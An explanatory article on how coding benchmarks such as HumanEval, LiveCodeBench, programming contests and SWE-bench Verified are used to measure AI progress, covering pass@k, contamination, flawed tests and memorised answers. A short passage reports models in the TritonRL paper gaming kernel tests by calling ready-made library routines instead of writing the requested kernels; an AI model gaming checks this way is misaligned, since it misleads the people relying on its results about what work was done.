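# Coding ability of large language models as a measure of AI progress

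## Why code is used to measure AI progress

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models on vast amounts of text, including a lot of computer code, and the models can then write working programs from a description in plain English. Researchers have measured this ability closely since the early 2020s. Programmers use the results to choose a tool. Forecasters and AI companies also use them to draw a much broader conclusion about how fast AI as a whole is improving.

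AI progress is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 5.7% tested code writing, while 18.5% tested reasoning. Code is prominent despite this because people put a lot of weight on a few well-known results.

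### How a model writes code

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, processes a request. Software converts the user's prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a piece of text. The model uses that sequence to produce new tokens one at a time, and the software converts them back into text. Code needs no separate process because it is also a sequence of tokens.

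When a model answers only once, without running its program, a misspelt name or a wrong guess about the contents of another file stays in the answer. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it judges the task done. At each step the model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding software carries out any tool request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, so an error message from a failed run is part of the model's next input. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of such requests before it finishes. Each one lengthens the prompt, and because a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter one when it passes a set length.

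A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits on time or cost. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 openly published coding agents and found large differences. Some follow a fixed sequence of steps, while others explore a branching tree of possible repairs, and they give the model between zero and 37 tools. A coding score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Rombaut chose not to compare the 13 agents by score because scores also depend on the wording of the instructions, the spending cap and the number of steps the scaffold allows.

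### How hidden tests grade the result

Suppose a model has to write a function, a small reusable piece of a program, that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader has hidden tests, automatic checks that the model does not see while working. One test supplies the list 3, 1, 2 and expects 2. Another supplies 4, 1, 3, 2 and expects 2.5, because the median of an even-length list is the average of the middle pair. A program that sorts the list and picks one middle item passes the first test but fails the second. A benchmark's pass rate is the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes all the required tests, so this task counts as failed. The tests have to stay hidden because a model that could read them could write code that returns the expected answers without computing the median.

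The grader can be very short. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a teaching version of about twenty lines. It saves the submitted code and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or the run exceeds three seconds. No person reads the code, so grading is fast, but the grade covers only what the program does on the chosen inputs, not whether another programmer could understand or extend it.

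### Why code became a favoured yardstick

Code is used to measure AI progress mainly because computers can grade it automatically. An essay or a legal brief needs expert readers, who are slow and expensive and often disagree, while a computer can grade thousands of programs overnight. In discussing why models are better at code than at running live computer systems, Beckett (2026) argues that automatic grading matters more than the volume of public code. Anyone can compile a candidate program, run it and compare the output with what they expected, easily enough to repeat the process at scale.

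Programmers have published a vast number of projects, along with records of what went wrong and how they fixed it, and benchmark designers can turn those records into tasks. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, consists of real problem reports from public software projects.

There is also a market for tools that do part of a programmer's work, because programmers' time is expensive. Rombaut reports that seven of the 13 agents had each collected more than 15,000 stars, the bookmarks that users leave on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a rough indication of demand, since stars are free and show interest rather than spending.

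Coding ability matters to AI companies in particular because they build models by writing software, so a model that programs well could help build its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests for this possibility. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's results on public models as evidence about the acceleration of AI research.

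Computers can check code automatically, which makes coding ability easy to improve as well as to test. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The reward is called verifiable if a computer can check it automatically. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the simplest verifiable reward for code, which is 1 if a program passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says this kind of practice requires a model to be able to start again from scratch, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Code meets these conditions, as do mathematics, formal logic and games, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists alongside it, but choosing a good research question does not. Companies can therefore train models on the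 same kind of signal that benchmarks use for grading, so coding scores may rise faster than abilities that a computer can't score.

### Three inferences from a coding score

A pass rate measures performance on one set of tasks. To draw a conclusion about AI progress from it, a reader has to infer coding skill from the score, useful software work from coding skill, and general AI progress from coding. Each inference depends on validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME, a school mathematics contest that bars calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can calculate with large numbers. Of the benchmark papers they reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence of validity.

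Some forecasters rely on all three inferences. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, has called METR's benchmark of software tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Others are more doubtful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automated grading favours well-defined problems over messy real work. METR's own staff also urge caution. Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people were reading too much into the group's best-known graph.

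### From a benchmark score to coding skill

A benchmark score can overstate a model's skill if the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. A model trained on the published solution to a contest problem may reproduce that solution but fail on a new problem of the same difficulty. The risk is widespread, since about four in ten of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

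Weak tests also inflate scores. If the tests in the median example used only lists of odd length, the faulty program would pass. *TritonRL* (2025), a paper on training models to write kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips), describes a real case in which models passed the tests by calling ready-made routines from a standard software library instead of writing the kernels they were asked for.

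Scores can also understate a model's ability, often because of the test conditions. An agent cannot test its work if its scaffold cannot run the project's code, and a spending cap may end an attempt before the agent finds a solution. It is uncertain how much a cap lowers scores. Rombaut cites earlier research in which failed attempts ran 12% to 82% longer than successful ones, so many of the attempts a cap cuts short would probably have failed anyway.

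A benchmark also fails to show differences in ability when it is saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score higher, and a better model would get about the same score as its predecessor.

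METR's time horizon estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimate becomes more uncertain when there are too few hard tasks. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR could only place its horizon between 5 and 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks.

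*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares trends on four measures of AI ability. Progress on three of them sped up around 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, did not. This result has two possible explanations. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and these limits could hide real gains. Epoch AI instead suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on this kind of setup. If so, part of the improvement on the other measures reflects practice under particular conditions. Epoch AI also cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace with confidence.

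### From coding skill to useful software work

In a benchmark task, somebody has already decided what needs doing, gathered the necessary files and written down what counts as success. Lee points out that in most jobs, tasks depend on one another, colleagues have to agree, goals change partway through, and people may still dispute whether the finished work is any good. A model can therefore have real programming skill and yet do less of a programmer's job than its scores suggest. In a review by Bean and colleagues that was not limited to coding, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

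The same artificial setting can make an agent look less useful than it is. Benchmarks mostly grade work an agent has done alone, whereas in practice a programmer can answer its questions and send the work back. In one of Bolin's examples, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's documentation, sees that something is missing and says so. Codex then continues with the whole conversation in its prompt. All-or-nothing grading would count the first version as a failure, although the user needed only one sentence to get it corrected. The faulty median function also scores zero, but a programmer who spots the problem with even-length lists can repair it in a minute and keep the rest.

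### From coding to AI progress in general

How well coding ability reflects general AI progress depends largely on how far gains in automatically graded areas will spill over into other tasks, a question Toner raises in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. If they spill over only a little, coding results exaggerate the general pace. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check, because the three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where computers can check the answers. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify.

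METR has tested models on some tasks beyond that limit. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But performance on such tasks is rising. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

Coding scores can also miss progress. A model that becomes better at understanding speech or interpreting medical scans does not score higher on a programming test. If coding agents help researchers build better models, improvements in coding may also lead to later gains in other fields, which current coding scores would not include. METR concluded in a heavily redacted study of November 2026 that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

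## HumanEval and programming contests: short problems with known answers

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, became a standard test of code-writing models soon after OpenAI released it in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to measure Codex, an early model trained on public code from GitHub. (OpenAI later reused the name Codex for its coding agent.) The problems have long been too easy for the best models, but researchers still use the scoring method and still face the same difficulties in interpreting its results.

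Each HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short description in English, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest, and the grader runs an average of 7.7 tests on it. In one easy problem, the function must add 1 to every number in a list. The largest version of Codex got this right in about 90% of attempts. In another problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in even positions. Codex got this right in 17% of attempts. A third problem includes a function that scrambles text by cutting it into groups of three characters and rotating each group, and the model must write a function that unscrambles it. Codex got this right in 0.5% of attempts, although a correct answer takes only a few lines.

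Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of them. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, solved none. GPT-J, an openly published model trained partly on code, solved 11.4%. A version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7%.

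### Pass@k: scoring several attempts

A language model picks each token partly by chance, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each problem, counted how many passed, and calculated how often a random selection of k of them would include at least one correct program. This estimate depends less on luck than generating only k programs and checking whether any of them works.

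It is easiest to start with the selections that fail. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. A selection fails if all k programs come from the n − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) such selections. Dividing by the total number of selections gives the probability of failure, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this figure over all the problems.

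Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for a problem and c = 3 are correct. Pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of correct programs. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to select five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those selections contain only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917. Pass@8 is 1 because only seven programs are wrong, so any selection of eight must include a correct one.

Chen and colleagues show that the simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, is biased because it treats the observed 30% as the model's true success rate. The observed rate may be above or below the true rate, and an underestimate lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it, so the results are too low on average. The formula based on selections is unbiased because each selection of k programs is itself a fair sample of k attempts.

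### Why a large k flatters a model

A weak model can score well if it is allowed many attempts at each problem. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and only one had to be correct. But a user benefits from a correct program only if there is some way to pick it out from the incorrect ones.

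Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to having an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best program. Their improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among 100 attempts. When they instead chose the program with the highest average probability per token under the model, the score was 44.5%. Without the tests, the extra 99 attempts added about seven percentage points instead of 40. Programmers who ask for a new function usually have no finished set of tests for it, so the smaller gain is closer to what they would get.

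The choice of k can change which model ranks first. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a pass@1 of 47.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and 43.3% for a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's openly published coding model. The OpenAI model is therefore the better choice for somebody who wants one answer, but at pass@100 Code Llama leads by 94.1% to 92.1%.

### EvalPlus and the saturation of HumanEval

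Some programs that passed HumanEval were wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a function ChatGPT wrote to return the numbers two lists have in common, in sorted order. The function sorted the numbers but then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. On HumanEval's inputs the numbers still came out in order, so the function passed, but it returns them in the wrong order when both lists are 6, 8, 1.

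Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to generate such inputs automatically. ChatGPT generates some awkward inputs from a problem's reference solution. Software then makes thousands of small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and throws out any input the problem does not allow. A submitted program passes if its output matches the reference solution's on every input. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per problem from fewer than ten to 764.

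Across 26 models, the extra tests cut pass@k by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. With those tests added, two openly published models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored higher than ChatGPT, which neither had beaten on the original tests. Some of HumanEval's errors also put models at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in the reference solutions and warn that vague descriptions can lead a capable model to write a reasonable program that the tests reject.

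Scores kept rising, and by 2023 *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* listed a pass@1 of 69.5% for a version of Phind-CodeLlama. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LiveCodeBench* that older coding benchmarks no longer showed the gap between GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and much smaller models, some of which scored higher. On newer contest problems, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model except Claude 3 Opus. HumanEval no longer distinguished between the models that people most wanted to compare, but it is still useful for testing models earlier in training. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining, the first stage of training, includes both HumanEval and EvalPlus among its tests.

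### LiveCodeBench: using dates to detect contamination

Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench to expose contamination. They collected problems from three contest websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded each one's publication date. A model's training data cannot include problems published after its cutoff date, so a model that does much better on earlier problems has probably seen some of them.

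By May 2024 the set held 511 problems from the previous 13 months, averaging 17 tests each. Three models scored sharply lower on LeetCode problems released after a certain date: August 2023 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, October 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and January 2024 for Codestral, from the French company Mistral. DeepSeek released its model in September 2023, and OpenAI gave November 2023 as GPT-4o's training cutoff.

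Contamination is a better explanation than LeetCode's problems becoming harder, because the three models' pass rates dropped at different dates, two of them close to the model's own release or cutoff. Harder problems should have lowered all three at the same time. The size of the effect is less certain, because LeetCode supplied 235 problems, or about 18 a month, and a monthly pass rate based on so few can change a good deal by chance.

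Jain and colleagues also compared each model's LiveCodeBench score with its HumanEval score. Some models did well on both, but others, mostly openly published models with additional training, did well only on HumanEval. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning that training had fitted these models too closely to one kind of problem. This can happen without leaked answers, since a model can be trained on thousands of exercises that resemble HumanEval's. Recording when each problem was published does not prevent overfitting, because a new contest problem may also resemble old ones.

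LiveCodeBench includes three other tasks: repairing a faulty program, predicting what a program will output, and working out the correct output from a problem's description alone. Models that were good at writing code tended to be good at these too, but their ranking changed somewhat. For example, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 at working out the correct output from a description. A single score for writing code therefore leaves out some differences in programming skill, even on short problems.

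New models have since scored much higher on the benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 87.2% on the sixth version for a small NVIDIA model of the same name, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

### How contest ratings work

A pass rate depends on how hard the chosen problems are. Contest ratings deal with this by placing solvers and problems on one scale. They use a version of the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. The chance that a solver succeeds is

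P = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − solver rating) / 400))

A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. Someone rated 2000 has a 1 / (1 + 10) chance, or about 9%, of solving a problem rated 2400. Another 400 points of difficulty reduces that to about 1%. After a contest, people who did better than the formula predicted gain points, and those who did worse lose them.

Jain and colleagues cite a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4 in 2023, which put it in the bottom 5% of participants. The rating formula would give it a 9% chance of solving a problem rated 800, which they classed as easy. They therefore left the hardest contest problems out of LiveCodeBench, since almost every model would have failed them and the results would not have distinguished one model from another.

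Three years later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reported a rating of 2320 for its model, above 99.6% of participants. Contest websites are open to anyone and most participants are far from the best, so the percentile makes the model look closer to the top programmers than it is. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test with harder contest problems, the same model solved 88.1% of the easy problems from early 2025, 39.2% of the medium ones and 0.7% of the hard ones. Researchers have turned to the finals of international competitions to compare AI with the strongest human programmers.

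### The 2025 Olympiad and collegiate finals

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for secondary-school students working alone. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three sharing one computer. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of both. IOI contestants get two five-hour sessions with three problems each. Each problem is worth 100 points, with partial credit, and a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. About one contestant in twelve receives gold. The 2025 ICPC final lasted five hours and had 12 problems, with no partial credit, and the top four teams received gold.

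OpenAI entered the online AI track of the 2025 IOI, with the same time limit and submission cap as the students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), its system would have placed sixth against the 330 human contestants. A year earlier, an OpenAI system built specially for the IOI had finished around the middle of the field and narrowly missed bronze. For 2025 the company used a group of general reasoning models, none of them trained for the contest. The improvement is therefore better evidence of a gain in general problem-solving than it would have been with a specialised system.

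At the ICPC World Finals that September, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system received the same problem documents as the students and that an official judge graded its programs during the contest. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining problem, the hardest, on its ninth submission. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher confirming that the system could run code but had no internet access.

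Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems at the same event, working remotely and starting ten minutes after the students. Google DeepMind (2025) gives its combined time as 677 minutes, a result that would have ranked second among the university teams. The total exceeds five hours because the ICPC sums the times from the start of the contest to each correct solution, plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong submission on that problem.

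### The 2026 results

The ICPC has not yet held its 2026 World Finals. It originally scheduled them for November 2026, but its website now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027. AI clearly won two other finals in 2026.

The first was the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, a contest among 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a system in an exhibition match there. The system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold that let it use more computing power on each problem, and it had no internet access.

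The system made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems in the first two hours of the contest before going on to win. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had usually solved every problem in earlier AtCoder contests within an hour, and that six months earlier it could not have solved most of the problems in this one.

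AtCoder also has a heuristic division, in which nobody knows the best possible answer and contestants compete for the highest score. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat OpenAI's model there. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won easily in 2026, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the model's score.

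The second win came at the IOI in August. Ficek and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, ran their own system during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600. Gold required 361.12, and the best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the same score for Xu. To the team's knowledge, no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. Five further runs after the contest, with a simpler version of the method, averaged 521.72, and the lowest scored 495.0, just below Xu. The system therefore outscored the best student in most runs, but by a modest margin.

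### How much of the score comes from the model

NVIDIA's paper is unusually informative because it gives results for each part of the system. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs per problem, and software chose and submitted ten that differed from one another. The model then received each program's score and used it in the next round. In the fifth round, it wrote 1,000 programs for the last ten submissions. The team used up to 760 NVIDIA graphics processors to produce all 1,800 programs per problem in time.

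On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds of ten submissions. Gold that year required 438.3 points, so the model reached it only with the search. The contest judge's feedback showed which programs were worth building on, a role much like that of the oracle in pass@k. Human contestants get the same feedback but do not have time to write 1,800 programs.

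For the live run, the team compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast so that it could make more attempts. This lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. The tradeoff made sense under contest rules, but it would be much less attractive in ordinary programming, where nobody scores each draft.

Specialised training also helped. The team collected 22,000 contest problems and trained a smaller model on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a stronger one. Its single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI rose from 130 to 280. Reinforcement learning that rewarded fully correct programs added only 11 more points. Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to work outside competitive programming.

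### What a contest win leaves out

The 2026 results are strong evidence of one ability, solving hard and unfamiliar programming problems. The systems could not have memorised the answers because the problems were new, and some of the best programmers in the world failed to solve them. At AtCoder, the system also recovered from hours of failed attempts. These results are difficult to reconcile with the claim that models only repeat code they have seen.

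Contest organisers choose problems that need a lot of thought and little code. Dębiak describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as requiring a lot of thinking but relatively easy to implement. A solution usually fits in one file, while a commercial program may have thousands of files, and a change to one can break another. Contests do not test whether a model can navigate a program of that size.

Like other benchmark tasks, a contest problem defines success in advance, by specifying the form of the input, the required output and the time limit. A customer who reports that "the export is slow" has specified none of this, so the programmer has to find out which export is slow, how fast it needs to be, and whether the program is the cause. Jain and colleagues removed problems with more than one correct answer from LiveCodeBench because such problems are awkward to grade automatically, but most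 requests in ordinary software work have more than one acceptable answer.

Nobody has to maintain a contest program, whereas a programmer at a company may need to change a colleague's code two years after it was written. AtCoder's heuristic division is closer to real work because its problems have no known best answer, but a computer still scores the submissions, and the code has no further use after the contest.

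## SWE-bench: repairing real software projects

SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering) tests models on real repairs to large existing programs, which programming contests leave out. The 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) come from 12 popular Python projects. AI companies later adopted a screened version, SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure of new models, and the best score on it rose from about 4% to 97%. Much of that rise reflects real progress, but reviewers have found faulty tests and leaked answers that make the highest scores hard to interpret.

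### From a resolved issue to a benchmark task

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which holds the project's files and a record of past changes. Users report faults or ask for features by opening an issue. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and either merge it into the project or reject it. Pull requests often include new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

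Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the programmer's fix and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing.

For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It submits a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove, and the grader runs two groups of hidden tests on the patched code. The first group fails on the old code and must now pass, to show that the fault is gone. The second group passes on the old code and must keep passing, to show that the patch has not broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

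The repositories average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the programmers' fixes average 33 lines. A model therefore has to find the few lines that need changing before it can repair them, whereas a HumanEval prompt contains everything the model needs.

### One task from start to grade

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user reported that one of its functions, kernS, crashed on the formula (2*x)/(x-1). The issue contains a three-line program that triggers the crash, the line where it happens and the error message, which shows that the function used a variable named kern before giving it a value.

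An agent starts with a copy of SymPy that still has the fault. It can run the user's program to reproduce the crash, then open the file containing kernS, which is named in the program's first line. For some formulas, the function reaches the faulty line without having set kern. The agent might set kern earlier, or skip the line when kern has no value. It then runs the user's program again to check that the error is gone, and submits its patch.

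The grader applies the patch and runs the test that the original programmer wrote, which gives kernS the same formula and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). The grader also runs older SymPy tests, so an agent that stopped the crash but broke the handling of another formula covered by those tests would fail the task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task, because the issue describes the fault clearly and the new test checks for exactly that fault.

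### SWE-bench Verified: screening out unfair tasks

Other tasks were close to impossible. In one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function accepted a setting named copy but ignored it, and asked whether there was a reason. The maintainers decided to warn people that they would remove the setting, and agreed on the wording of the warning while discussing the pull request. The hidden test requires that exact wording. A model sees only the user's issue report, so it would fail even if it made the setting work.

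OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to look for such problems in 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI removed it if any one of them raised a serious objection. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. In total, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

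With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in Verified, compared with 16% in the original benchmark. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which explains part of the difference. But scores were also higher among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark understated what models could do.

The screening also narrowed the benchmark by removing vague requests, which are common in ordinary work. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of them. Those estimates may be too low. When METR timed engineers on four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, the engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

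The tasks are not very varied either. By Willison's count, 231 of the 500 come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

### From 2% to 97%

In 2023 the best model on the original benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files whose words matched the issue, and the model had to write its patch in one attempt, without an agent's tools. In almost half of the tasks, the files retrieved within a 27,000-token limit included none of those that needed changing. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

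Coding agents can search a repository for themselves and test their changes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on how well agents review software designs, reports that the best score on Verified rose from an initial 4.4% to 79.2% in December 2025 and 97% in September 2026.

Better scaffolds account for some of this improvement. Brand and Denain note that GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with one scaffold and 33.2% with another, and that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. But most of the improvement came from the models. Willison reports that Claude 4.5 Opus solved 76.8% with a very simple scaffold that gives every model the same basic tools, more than twice GPT-4o's best result in 2024.

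Progress then seemed to slow. Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models' limits or from faults in the tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of the hardest Verified tasks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

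The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required particular details of the code. In one task, a user of the code checker Pylint asked for its diagrams to show the declared types of variables. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue does not mention. A model that did everything the user asked but gave the function a different name would fail, because the tests would stop with an error before checking its work.

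Another 18.8% had tests for things the description left out. One such task comes from a pull request that resolved three issues with a SymPy function. The tests cover all three, but the model receives the text of only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach to draw out more detail. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini reproduced the fix to a Django fault, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. Claude reproduced, word for word, a code comment from above the changed lines in an astronomy library. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and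 reviewed the published examples by hand.

Such memories can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a setting called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added that setting around version 4.1.

Earlier studies had also found signs of memorisation. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the fault, and the models were right up to 76% of the time. A model can sometimes answer correctly without remembering the fix, because the issue may reveal the file, as the kernS report does.

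Comparing performance with other tasks is therefore more informative. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reports that models were six times better at finding the edited files on Verified than on the comparison tasks. General familiarity with well-known projects such as Django could explain part of that gap, but it would also make Verified easier than work on code the model has never seen.

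### What a 97% score implies

In its audit, OpenAI considered about 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%) flawed, which is 16.4% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve without knowing the answer, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 that the reviewers considered flawed.

The model may have produced some of these 67 answers without having memorised them, because a flawed test can reject many correct programs and still accept others. A model could choose the name get_annotation because it suits the function's purpose, or notice and repair the two SymPy faults that the description omitted. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them in some of its 64 runs.

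The number of flawed tasks is also uncertain. Brand and Denain examined 40 of 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified, or 25 to 50 tasks, was faulty. If so, a model scoring 97% would have passed at least 10 to 35 faulty tasks.

The score is still evidence of considerable skill. Even if the model passed all 82 flawed tasks from memory, it also passed 403 of the other 418 (96%). Memory may have helped with those too, because their fixes are also public. But a model that solves nearly all of them can very probably make small, well-described repairs to familiar Python projects.

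Gains near the top of the scale are much weaker evidence of progress than earlier gains. A rise from 84% to 97% means 65 more solved tasks, the same as a rise from 30% to 43%. But most of the tasks behind the earlier rise have fair tests, while many of those behind the later one may require the model to guess or remember a detail it wasn't given.

### SWE-Bench Pro: larger changes and less familiar code

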